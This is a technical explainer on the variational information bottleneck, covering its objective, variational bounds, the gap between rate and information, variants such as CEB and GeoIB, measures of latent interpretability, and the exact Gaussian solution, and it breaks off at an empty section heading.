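# The variational information bottleneck and interpretable latent representations: how the bottleneck weight trades accuracy against compression

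## What is an information bottleneck, and what makes a representation interpretable?

An information bottleneck limits how much a model's internal code can retain about its input while still being useful for predicting a target. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) stated the idea as a problem in information theory. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) turned it into a way of training neural networks, the variational information bottleneck (VIB). The bottleneck weight β sets how strict the limit is. A code that retains less leaves less for a person to decipher, so researchers have tried using bottlenecks to make models that people can understand.

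Alemi and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9, each made of 784 pixels. Their encoder maps each image X to a Gaussian distribution over possible codes, with its own centre and spread. The network draws one point at random from that distribution. This point is the latent representation Z, a list of 256 numbers in their main experiment and two in another. The decoder receives only Z and outputs a probability for each of the ten possible labels Y.

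The randomness limits how much information a code can carry. Without it, a single number of unlimited precision could in principle store a whole image, so even a short list of numbers could hold a lot of information. Noise blurs nearby codes together. If the clouds of codes for two images overlap heavily, no decoder can reliably identify which image a code came from.

### Information in bits

Entropy, H(Y), measures uncertainty about a variable: it is the average of −log₂ p(y) over the values the variable can take. For ten equally likely digits it comes to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the digit down. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the same uncertainty is 2.30 nats.)

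The mutual information I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is the drop in the entropy of Y from learning Z. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the digit that remains once Z is known. Suppose Z records only whether the digit is even or odd. Five digits remain possible, so H(Y|Z) = log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and Z carries exactly 1 bit about Y.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(p‖q) is the average, under p, of log₂(p/q); it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Before we see Z, each digit has probability 1/10. Once we know the digit is even, each even digit has probability 1/5, and the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This equals the mutual information just computed because the two quantities are related in general. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and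 Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use the identity that I(X;Z) is the average, over inputs, of the KL divergence between the code distribution for that input and the code distribution over all inputs. VIB penalises a quantity of this form.

The information bottleneck assumes that the encoder uses only the image X, so once X is fixed, the label Y has no further influence on the code Z. This is usually written as a chain, Y – X – Z. It implies the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that processing X cannot create information about Y that X lacked. By the same reasoning, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so the code cannot hold more bits about the digit than about the image.

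### The bottleneck problem and its weight

Before 1999, information theory already had an account of lossy compression called rate distortion theory, which finds the shortest code for a given level of error. Tishby and colleagues objected that someone must first specify which errors count, and for speech nobody knows the right specification. Yet a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave and loses nothing that matters if only the words matter. They therefore used a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant. If Y is the transcript, the relevant part of the sound is whatever helps to predict the words. Choosing the speaker's identity as Y would make a different part relevant. What a bottleneck retains therefore depends on the target that a researcher picks.

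In the notation of Alemi and colleagues, the problem is to choose an encoder that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

with β at zero or above. The expression rewards each bit about the target and subtracts β for each bit about the input.

As a toy example, suppose each of the ten digits comes in eight equally likely handwriting styles, independent of the digit. There are then 80 equally likely images, so the input entropy is log₂ 80 = 6.32 bits.

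| What the code records | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and style | 6.32 | 3.32 | 2.69 |
| Digit only | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Even or odd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Style only | 3.00 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0, the full copy and the digit-only code score the same because there is no penalty for extra detail. With any small positive β, the digit-only code scores higher. Above β = 1, no code scores higher than one that records nothing, because I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Z).

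Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. With β as above, it satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β).

An input is assigned to a given code with high probability when the two imply similar predictions about Y. Two images that differ in every pixel but imply the same probabilities over digits therefore get the same distribution over codes, and a larger β tolerates larger differences in the predictions. The paper derives this KL divergence as the measure of error rather than assuming it. The equation is only a formal solution, because p(y|z) itself depends on the encoder. The paper's algorithm for solving it by repeated substitution needs the full joint distribution of X and Y, which no one has for photographs. VIB avoids this requirement by replacing both mutual informations with bounds that a network can estimate from samples.

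Papers differ in which term they multiply by the weight β. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), with β on the *prediction* term. In their version, β = 0 maps every input to a single point, and increasing β without limit favours arbitrarily fine detail. Much later work keeps that form, including *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016), where small β means high compression. Dividing their expression by their β and reversing its sign gives the one above, so their β is 1/β here. A value of 100 in such a paper corresponds to 0.01 here, and increasing β there *weakens* compression. All values from here on follow the convention of Alemi and colleagues, in which larger β means more compression.

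The bottleneck approximates what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic. Achille and Soatto call a representation sufficient if it preserves everything the input reveals about the target, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal if it has the smallest I(X;Z) among sufficient ones. In the table, the full copy is sufficient but not minimal, the digit-only code is both, and the even-or-odd code is not sufficient. Exact sufficiency is a demanding standard. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that, outside one special family of distributions, the dimension of a sufficient statistic depends on the sample size. The bottleneck relaxes this standard by letting a code give up a little information about Y in exchange for a large reduction in I(X;Z).

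Compressing a sufficient code as far as possible removes irrelevant detail without anyone having to list in advance what is irrelevant. Call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the input but has no bearing on the target, as handwriting style does here. Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient code obeys I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y). For the full copy, the right-hand side is 6.32 − 3.32 = 3 bits, which is exactly the style information it carries. For the digit-only code, it is zero.

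The bottleneck does not determine how the surviving information is arranged. Achille and Soatto note that a code with these properties is never unique, since any one-to-one recoding preserves them. Swapping the labels of the digit-only code, or rotating and stretching a two-dimensional one, changes the axes but leaves every number in the table the same. This is the main reason why compression need not make a code interpretable.

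### What researchers measure when they call a latent space interpretable

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and they doubt that a single best measure exists. For example, using only a few inputs may make a model of tabular medical data interpretable, but using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable. Their general method minimises prediction error plus a constant times an interpretability penalty. The VIB objective has the same form, with the information rate in place of the penalty, but that rate may not measure interpretability. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they accept that there is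 almost always one between accuracy and sparsity. Compression is closer to sparsity than to interpretability, so a large β may reduce accuracy without making the model easier to understand.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) distinguishes intrinsic interpretability, which a model has by design, from post-hoc interpretability, which comes from applying explanation methods to an opaque model after training. A small decision tree is the standard example of the intrinsic kind. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice where the stakes are high, and that designers should build interpretable models instead. VIB falls between the two kinds because its constraint acts during training, but the encoder is still an opaque network, and people usually interpret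 the code afterwards with plots and probes.

Six kinds of evidence recur in the literature on bottlenecks, and they can disagree.

The easiest measure to compute is the number of active dimensions. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts a latent dimension of a variational autoencoder (VAE) as informative if its expected KL divergence from the prior exceeds a threshold. A VAE is a close relative of VIB that reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, and the prior is the reference distribution towards which training pulls the codes. *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) uses another common rule, under which a dimension is active if the variance of its code's centre across inputs is above 0.01. Both rules give the number of active dimensions but don't show what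 each one represents.

A representation can also be interpretable in the sense that a person can read a plot of it. Alemi and colleagues drew the two-dimensional codes of 1,000 test images as ellipses, coloured by digit. At moderate bottleneck weights, a viewer can see which digits the network separates and where its classifications are uncertain. But the colours come from the labels, and the axes don't correspond to named features.

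Disentanglement scores ask for more, namely that each latent dimension track one underlying factor of variation, such as size or position. They require data whose true factors are known, which in practice mostly means synthetic images. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the three most common scores on artificial codes whose quality they controlled:

- MCC pairs each latent dimension with one factor and averages the correlations. It gave a perfect 1.0 to a code that had kept a single factor and dropped all the others, and 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many dimensions as samples.
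- R² measures how well a simple predictor recovers the factors from the whole code. It resisted the noise, but it cannot tell a code with one factor per dimension from one that mixes them all.
- DCI-D checks whether each dimension matters for only one factor. It fell close to zero for mixed codes that had lost no information.

Older results are similar. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) reports that in one large study, five of six scores correlated on dSprites, a set of simple images of shapes that differ in size, rotation and position, but correlated only mildly on more realistic data. The scores can also disagree with visual inspection. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), models with almost perfect scores had generally learnt only two of five factors well.

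Physics offers a firmer reference for judging interpretability, because the variables that should appear are known beforehand. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) coloured a two-dimensional latent space by a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and both varied smoothly across it. The choice of test still mattered when the latent space had eight dimensions. Nonlinear estimators put its effective dimension at about two, but principal component analysis, which finds only linear structure, did not recover the correct geometry because the code represented the angle nonlinearly.

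When people choose the names of a model's variables, interpretability depends on whether each variable encodes what its name describes. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-labelled concepts, such as a tumour's grade, and then predicts the outcome from those concepts. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe how the learnt concepts can encode extra information, a problem called concept leakage. If treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, training can encode that fact in the value for "grade", so a clinician who reads or corrects the value is no longer dealing with grade alone. They measure leakage by comparing how much information the learnt concepts and the true concepts carry about the outcome.

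The companion test is to correct a wrong concept by hand and see whether the final prediction improves. Parisini and colleagues regard this as the only robust indicator of interpretability in such models, and found that their leakage scores strongly predict the result. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise treats leakage as harmful to both interpretability and interventions. However, the link between leakage and the effect of interventions is looser than these papers suggest. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined two information-theoretic conditions that earlier work had proposed as signs of harmless leakage. They constructed cases that meet one condition exactly and the other as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concept still makes the prediction worse by an arbitrarily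 large margin.

All of these are proxies for whether a person understands the code. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) sorts evaluations into real tasks with people, simplified tasks with people, and proxies that involve no people. Most bottleneck research relies on proxies. Ross, Chen and colleagues used a simplified task in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), asking participants to turn one dial per latent dimension to make a generated image match a target. On MNIST, with five continuous dials or their equivalent and 15 participants per model, people completed 38% of the reconstructions with a plain autoencoder and 72% with a model whose training separated digit identity from the other dimensions.

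Even tests with people can give conflicting results. Ross and colleagues also asked participants to guess the value of one hidden dimension from example pictures. On a set of synthetic curves, people scored 81% with the tangled autoencoder and 65% with a model whose dimensions were the true generating factors, although the difference was not statistically significant after the study corrected for multiple comparisons. The autoencoder's example pictures varied so little that the right answer was sometimes obvious at a glance, and one participant described the method as "blind trust" in "visual matching".

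## How does the variational objective train a network to compress?

The objective I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) is easy to write down, but nobody can compute either of its terms for a deep network. The encoder supplies p(z|x), the distribution of codes for one image. I(X;Z) compares this with p(z), the distribution of codes over all images:

p(z) = ∫ p(z|x) p(x) dx

The integral runs over every possible 784-pixel image, weighted by a probability p(x) that no one knows. I(Z;Y) needs the true probability of each digit given a code:

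p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) dx / p(z)

This adds a second unknown, p(y|x), and divides by the first integral. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) proves that even when all the probabilities are known, no efficient algorithm can solve every case of the exact problem unless P = NP.

Alemi and colleagues replaced the two unknown distributions with substitutes that a computer can evaluate. They chose substitutes whose errors always have a known direction.

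### Two substitutions, two bounds

Take the prediction term first. From the definition of mutual information,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|z)],

where E denotes an average over codes and labels. (Logarithms are natural from here on, so information is in nats unless stated otherwise.) Let q(y|z) be any other rule for predicting the label from the code. The KL divergence of p(y|z) from q(y|z) is never negative, so E[ln p(y|z)] ≥ E[ln q(y|z)], and therefore

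I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ln q(y|z)].

The decoder is this rule q. H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. *Exploring the Trade-Off in the Variational Information Bottleneck for Regression* makes the same point for continuous targets, where H(Y) is hard to estimate but still constant. The remaining term, with its sign reversed, is the cross-entropy −E[ln q(y|z)], the usual loss for training a classifier.

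The bound falls short of I(Z;Y) by the average KL divergence between p(y|z) and q(y|z), so a poor decoder can give a good code a low bound. With the earlier code that records only whether a digit is even or odd, a decoder that gives probability 1/5 to each of the five digits of the recorded parity recovers the full 1 bit (0.69 nats). A decoder that ignores the code and gives every digit probability 1/10 produces a bound of zero for the same code.

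For the compression term, start from

I(X;Z) = E[ln p(z|x)] − E[ln p(z)].

The same argument gives E[ln p(z)] ≥ E[ln r(z)] for any distribution r(z), the prior. Subtracting the smaller quantity leaves a larger result:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[ln p(z|x) − ln r(z)] = average over x of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) calls the right-hand side the rate. Alemi and colleagues used a standard Gaussian for r(z), with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.

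Together, the lower bound on the rewarded term and the upper bound on the penalised term put a floor under the whole objective. Raising the floor is the same as minimising the VIB loss over N training examples:

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−ln q(yₙ|z)] + β KL[p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)] },

with z drawn from the encoder's distribution for xₙ. The floor touches the true objective when the decoder equals p(y|z) and the prior equals p(z), as *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* shows. If the decoder has to reconstruct the input instead of a label, the same loss trains a β-VAE, the unsupervised counterpart of VIB.

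### One training step

Each training step begins with a small batch of labelled images. In the main MNIST experiment of Alemi and colleagues, the encoder passes an image's 784 pixels through two layers of 1,024 units and outputs 512 numbers. The first 256 are the means μ, one per latent dimension. The softplus function, ln(1 + eᵃ), turns the other 256 into positive standard deviations σ.

The next operation is a random draw, which creates a difficulty. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss would change if μ or σ changed slightly, and a draw from a distribution is not a function that one can differentiate. The reparameterisation trick gets round this by generating the randomness outside the network. A random number generator supplies ε from a standard Gaussian, and the code is

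z = μ + σε.

With μ = 2, σ = 0.1 and a draw of ε = −0.5, the code z is 1.95. For a given ε, z is a deterministic function of μ and σ, with derivatives 1 and ε.

The decoder in this experiment is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which converts ten scores into ten probabilities. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8, the cross-entropy for that image is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats. The KL term has an exact formula for Gaussians, so it needs no sampling. The software adds the two terms, differentiates the sum and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it. The cross-entropy affects the encoder and the decoder, while the KL term affects only the encoder. One draw of ε per image is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

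The network compresses because the KL term penalizes precise, widely spaced codes, and only a large enough improvement in prediction can offset the penalty. This procedure does not measure I(X;Z) at any point.

### What one latent dimension costs

For a Gaussian code with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a standard Gaussian prior, each dimension contributes

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The formula comes from averaging ln p(z|x) − ln r(z) over z drawn from p(z|x). Under that distribution, (z − μ)²/σ² averages to 1 and z² averages to μ² + σ². The KL divergences of separate dimensions add up when their noise is independent.

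At μ = 0 and σ = 1, the code distribution equals the prior and the KL divergence between them is zero. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 3.81 nats, or 5.49 bits. The mean's distance from zero contributes 2 nats, and the low noise contributes 1.81.

The derivatives of the compression penalty are βμ for the mean and β(σ − 1/σ) for the standard deviation, so gradient descent on the penalty moves the mean towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the derivatives are 2β and −9.9β, so the gradient towards adding noise is about five times as large as the gradient towards reducing the mean.

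Whether a dimension is worth using depends on how much it helps the decoder. Suppose one dimension records whether the digit is even or odd, with a positive mean for even digits and an equal negative mean for odd ones, and no other dimension carries this information. The decoder uses only the sign of z. The table gives amounts in nats per image, and the net benefit is the reduction in cross-entropy minus β times the KL divergence.

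| Mean and noise | Cost (rate) | Saving in cross-entropy | Net at β = 0.01 | Net at β = 0.2 | Net at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = ±2, σ = 0.1 | 3.81 | 0.69 | +0.66 | −0.07 | −3.11 |
| μ = ±1, σ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.23 |
| μ = 0, σ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.01, the precise code in the first row adds only 0.038 nats to the loss and removes 0.69, so keeping it lowers the total. At β = 1 it adds 3.81 nats, which is more than the 2.30 nats of uncertainty in the whole digit label. No dimension that adds this much could lower the total loss on a ten-class problem, however informative it was.

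In the middle row, which lies between these extremes, the two clouds of codes are closer together and overlap slightly, so the sign of z is wrong about 2.3% of the time. This blurred code reduces the prediction loss less than the precise code does, but its rate is much lower. At β = 0.2 it gives a net benefit, while the precise code no longer does. Raising the weight therefore makes a dimension noisier and moves its means towards zero before switching it off. At β = 1 no code can give a net benefit, just as in the exact problem, because the rate is never below I(X;Z).

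### Why a falling rate need not mean less information

The rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the difference between them has an exact form. Adding and subtracting ln p(z) inside the average gives

rate = E[ln p(z|x) − ln p(z)] + E[ln p(z) − ln r(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)].

*Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) credits this split to Hoffman and Johnson, and *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) treats it as standard. The first part is the information the code carries about the input. The second measures how poorly the codes for all inputs, taken together, fit the prior, and it can be large even when the code carries little information.

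The even-or-odd code shows how the rate can exceed the information z carries about the image. In the first row of the table, z falls into one of two narrow, well-separated clouds, and knowing which one reveals exactly ln 2 = 0.69 nats about the image. The rate is 3.81 nats. The remaining 3.11 nats are misfit, because a standard Gaussian puts most of its probability near zero, where this encoder places no codes. In the second row, the information is between 0.58 and 0.69 nats. The second code's rate is 2.99 nats lower than the first's, but its information is at most 0.11 nats lower. Someone who looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that the network had discarded most of its information about the image.

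A more extreme case is an encoder that assigns μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 to every image. The dimension then carries no information about the input, yet its rate is still 3.81 nats. It would count as active under the KL-threshold rule but not under the variance rule. Training to convergence should remove such a dimension, since moving it to the prior would not reduce accuracy, but a half-trained network may still have such dimensions.

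The rate is an upper bound on how much information the code holds about the input, so a rate of 1 nat means the code holds at most 1 nat. A high rate doesn't show that the code holds a lot of information, and a fall from one high rate to another doesn't show that the code holds less than before.

The same bookkeeping extends to the entire loss. Writing out both gaps gives

J = H(Y) − [I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)] + decoder gap + β × prior gap,

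where the decoder gap is the average KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)] and the prior gap is KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]. Training can lower J by finding a better trade-off, by improving the decoder or by rearranging the codes to look more Gaussian. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) derives a related decomposition for a model whose encoder also sees the answer Y. Once the decoder and prior fit perfectly, its objective favours putting information about the answer into Z only when β is below 1.

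Penalising the prior gap pulls all the codes into one compact region around zero, which may make a plot of them easier to interpret. But β then also penalises the shape of the latent space, so two models trained at the same β can hold different amounts of information if one has a flexible prior and the other a fixed Gaussian.

One remedy is to learn the prior r(z). The bound is exact when r(z) equals p(z), and a flexible r(z) can come close to p(z). An early method by Chalk, Marre and Tkačik used a product of Student's t-distributions and adjusted their scale and shape during training. Alemi and colleagues acknowledge that the three derived the same bound independently. Other researchers have changed the estimate of I(X;Z) more fundamentally.

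### Estimating the information from the codes themselves

With a finite training set, p(z) is not entirely unknown. It is a mixture of N Gaussian clouds, one for each training image. The entropy of such a mixture has no simple formula, but Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2019), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, used an upper bound on I(X;Z) that needs only the KL divergences between pairs of clouds. When every cloud has the same noise σ and the encoder places image i at f(xᵢ), the bound is

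Î(X;Z) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / 2σ²) ].

The exponential is close to 1 for two images whose codes nearly coincide, and close to 0 for two whose codes lie many standard deviations apart. If all the codes are far apart, the estimate is ln N, meaning the code identifies the individual image. If the codes form c equally large, tight and well-separated clusters, the estimate is ln c. For the first even-or-odd code above, the formula gives the correct value of 0.69 nats, whereas the rate was 3.81. For the blurred version it also gives 0.69, which is slightly too high. The formula doesn't include a prior, so the codes can lie anywhere.

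Comparing every pair in a batch of n images takes more computation, on the order of n² operations against n for VIB. Training is also sensitive to the initial noise level. If the noise is too small, the noisy codes for different images barely overlap, so the estimate stays at ln N, its gradient almost vanishes, and the network cannot start to compress. If the noise is too large, it overwhelms the signal from the labels and the code can collapse.

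Kolchinsky and colleagues compared the two methods using a five-dimensional code, the same noise model for both and a standard Gaussian prior for VIB. They squared the compression term in both methods, which made training numerically more robust. They also used random sampling to estimate I(X;Z) accurately for both methods, instead of using VIB's rate as the estimate, so the comparison measures compression fairly. The table shows how many bits about the target each code supplied on test data when I(X;Z) was log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

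| Dataset | Nonlinear IB | VIB |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.99 | 2.88 |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| California housing prices | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The differences are small but consistent. The latent space changed more, at least for the housing data. One straight line through the five-dimensional space accounted for 99.8% of the variance of the nonlinear IB codes, but only 69% for VIB. Since the target is a single number, the price, a code that lies along a line is easier to read, because a person can go from one end to the other and see what changes. The VIB model in this comparison used one noise level for all inputs, whereas the original method lets the noise vary from image to image, so the comparison doesn't show how the original would have done. The same group's preprint, *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (2017), contains no such comparison because the group couldn't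 reproduce the published VIB results with its own implementation, even after long correspondence with the VIB researchers.

*Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* changes the noise the encoder adds rather than the estimator. Mutual information has an exact expression under this noise, so the method doesn't need a prior that might fit poorly.

### Giving each class its own prior

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) starts from a different complaint. VIB rewards information about the label through one term and penalises it through the other, because I(X;Z) includes whatever the code knows about Y. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, separated the two parts with the identity

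I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The left-hand side is the information about the image that remains once the label is known, such as handwriting style. CEB penalises only this residual. Substituting the identity into the bottleneck objective shows that the two problems are equivalent, with the residual weighted by β/(1 − β) relative to I(Z;Y). Equal weights in CEB therefore correspond to β = 0.5.

In practice, CEB differs from VIB in its bound, which replaces the single prior r(z) with a learned distribution b(z|y) for each class. Its penalty is the average of ln p(z|x) − ln b(z|y). If the class priors have noise 0.1 and are centred on +2 for even digits and −2 for odd digits, the first code in the earlier table has a penalty of zero instead of 3.81 nats. Fischer points out that CEB's target is also easier to interpret, because a residual of zero means the code contains nothing beyond the label,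 whereas a VIB rate has no such reference point. He also warns that VIB's rate can settle at I(X;Y), the ideal amount, while the code captures less.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, gave a very simple implementation. The encoder adds noise of standard deviation 1 to its output, and the model learns one mean vector per class. On average, the penalty is half the squared distance between an image's code and the mean of its class. Training pulls the codes for images of the same class towards a common point, but it doesn't pull the classes towards zero. A plot of these codes should show clearly which class an image belongs to, but it will show less and less about how the members of a class differ, which is a loss if a person wants to understand those differences.

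Fischer and Alemi argued that CEB approximates the bottleneck objective more tightly than VIB, because VIB's single prior for all classes gives a looser bound on the residual. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, later showed that neither bound is tighter in general; they can be ordered only by restricting the encoders, decoders and priors. They suggest that CEB may do better in experiments because its loss is easier to optimise, or because it is a useful loss in its own right.

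CEB's penalty also exceeds the quantity it bounds, I(X;Z|Y), by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of codes in a class and the learned b(z|y). *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) avoids learned priors by estimating both CEB terms from the codes in each batch. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves that a code can carry information without incurring a conditional penalty if it depends on the input only through the condition, here the class. The even-or-odd code is an example. The paper therefore keeps the ordinary KL term alongside the conditional one to limit the total information.

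### GeoIB and the problem of checking compression

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) keeps the KL term and subtracts an entropy term from the loss, which discourages overconfident predictions. This does not change the gap between rate and information. In *GeoIB*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) aim to replace the compression term itself because, they argue, the usual bounds control I(X;Z) only indirectly. Their method multiplies the sum of two penalties by β.

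The first penalty uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are regardless of how they are parameterised. Half its square approximates the KL divergence when the distributions are close, but the two differ widely when a code is far from the prior. For μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, half the squared distance is about 11.6, while the KL divergence is 3.81. More importantly, the penalty still measures the distance from each code to the prior r(z), not to p(z), so this half of the method has the same prior gap as VIB. Wang and colleagues note that for a standard Gaussian prior one can simply use the exact KL formula, which is VIB's own penalty.

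The second penalty measures how strongly the mean of the code responds to small changes in the input, relative to the noise. Because it does not involve the prior, an encoder that gives every image the same code scores zero wherever that code lies. The penalty bounds the mutual information only locally, by treating the encoder as linear around each input and limiting how much the inputs vary there.

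In the main comparison, with β = 0.0001 and 128 latent dimensions, GeoIB was more accurate than VIB on all three image datasets: 99.28% against 98.72% on MNIST, 85.54% against 82.65% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 97.01% against 95.85% on a task of classifying faces by gender. GeoIB took 1.8 to 2.2 times as long to train. The evidence that it compresses better is weaker, because Wang and colleagues estimated I(X;Z) with MINE, which trains an additional network to find a lower bound on mutual information. A low estimate may mean that the code contains little information about the input, or that the additional network failed to detect the information it contains.

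On MNIST, all five methods in the comparison had readings between 1.69 and 1.86 for the information their codes carry about the image. These readings are too low, whether the unit is nats or bits, unless the accuracy came from codes without noise. To classify ten about equally common digits with almost 99% accuracy, a code must carry at least 2.2 nats about the label, and therefore at least as much about the image. On CIFAR-10, GeoIB had the highest reading of the five, 1.01 against 0.87 for VIB, so even on this measure its gain in accuracy there did not come with stronger compression.

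## What happens to accuracy and the latent space as the weight rises?

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) derives an exact solution to the bottleneck problem when the input and the target are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their components follows a bell curve. The solution shows the effect of raising β without the complications of neural networks, approximate bounds and finite training sets.

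### A case with an exact answer

In the Gaussian case, the best code is a linear function of the input, given by a matrix, plus noise. Canonical correlation analysis finds the matrix. It looks for the weighted sum of the inputs and the weighted sum of the targets that correlate most strongly with each other, then for the next strongest pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Using these weighted sums as coordinates splits the problem into one-dimensional problems, each with its own correlation ρ.

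Take one of these coordinates, x, scaled to variance 1. Its latent dimension is z = αx + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α is the gain, or signal strength. This dimension carries ½ log₂(1 + α²) bits about the input. About the target it carries

½ log₂(1 + α²) − ½ log₂(1 + (1 − ρ²)α²) bits.

When α is tiny, the second amount is ρ² times the first. So the first sliver of information about the input yields ρ² bits about the target per bit, and each further bit yields less. Since every bit costs β, the dimension is worth having only if β is below ρ². When it is, the best gain and the resulting amounts of information are

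α² = (ρ² − β) / [β(1 − ρ²)]

bits about X = ½ log₂[ρ²(1 − β) / (β(1 − ρ²))]

bits about Y = ½ log₂[(1 − β) / (1 − ρ²)].

Suppose the input and target are correlated along two independent dimensions, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. Each dimension switches off when the weight reaches its squared correlation, which is 0.81 for the first and 0.25 for the second. In total, the input holds 1.41 bits of information about the target.

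| β | Active dimensions | Bits about X | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 6.88 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.42 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.81 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the latent representation's information about the input but loses only 0.14 bits about the target. Raising it further to 0.5 loses another 0.56 bits about the target and one of the two latent dimensions. The weight therefore determines how many dimensions the representation keeps, and the dimension most weakly related to the target is lost first.

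The number of dimensions drops in whole steps, but the information decreases gradually. As β approaches the threshold at which a dimension disappears, that dimension's gain α shrinks to zero, leaving only noise. Chechik and colleagues call these changes structural phase transitions, by analogy with physics.

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, restate the solution to show that the code uses the same input directions at every β, and that β sets only their gains. In this case, a stronger bottleneck never uncovers a feature that a weaker one missed.

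But the gains can still mislead someone who judges a latent dimension's importance by its spread. Canonical correlation analysis weights the two directions in the example by their correlations, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. On the same data, the ratio in the bottleneck solution is 3.6 to 1 when β is close to zero, 4.3 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 6.9 to 1 at β = 0.2. Chechik and colleagues note that the two methods may therefore suggest very different conclusions about which factors matter.

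Whether a given β is strong or weak also depends on the data. In one illustration, two inputs are only weakly related to a single target, with a squared correlation of 0.05. The best code is already empty at β = 0.067, a weight that would keep both dimensions in the example above. At β = 0.01 the code keeps one dimension, and two mirror-image solutions are equally good, because reversing an axis doesn't change how much information the code holds about the inputs or the target.

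Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the same problem using measures of dependence based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences instead of mutual information. They found a similar series of transitions, so the stepwise loss of dimensions is not specific to mutual information.

### The first sweeps on images

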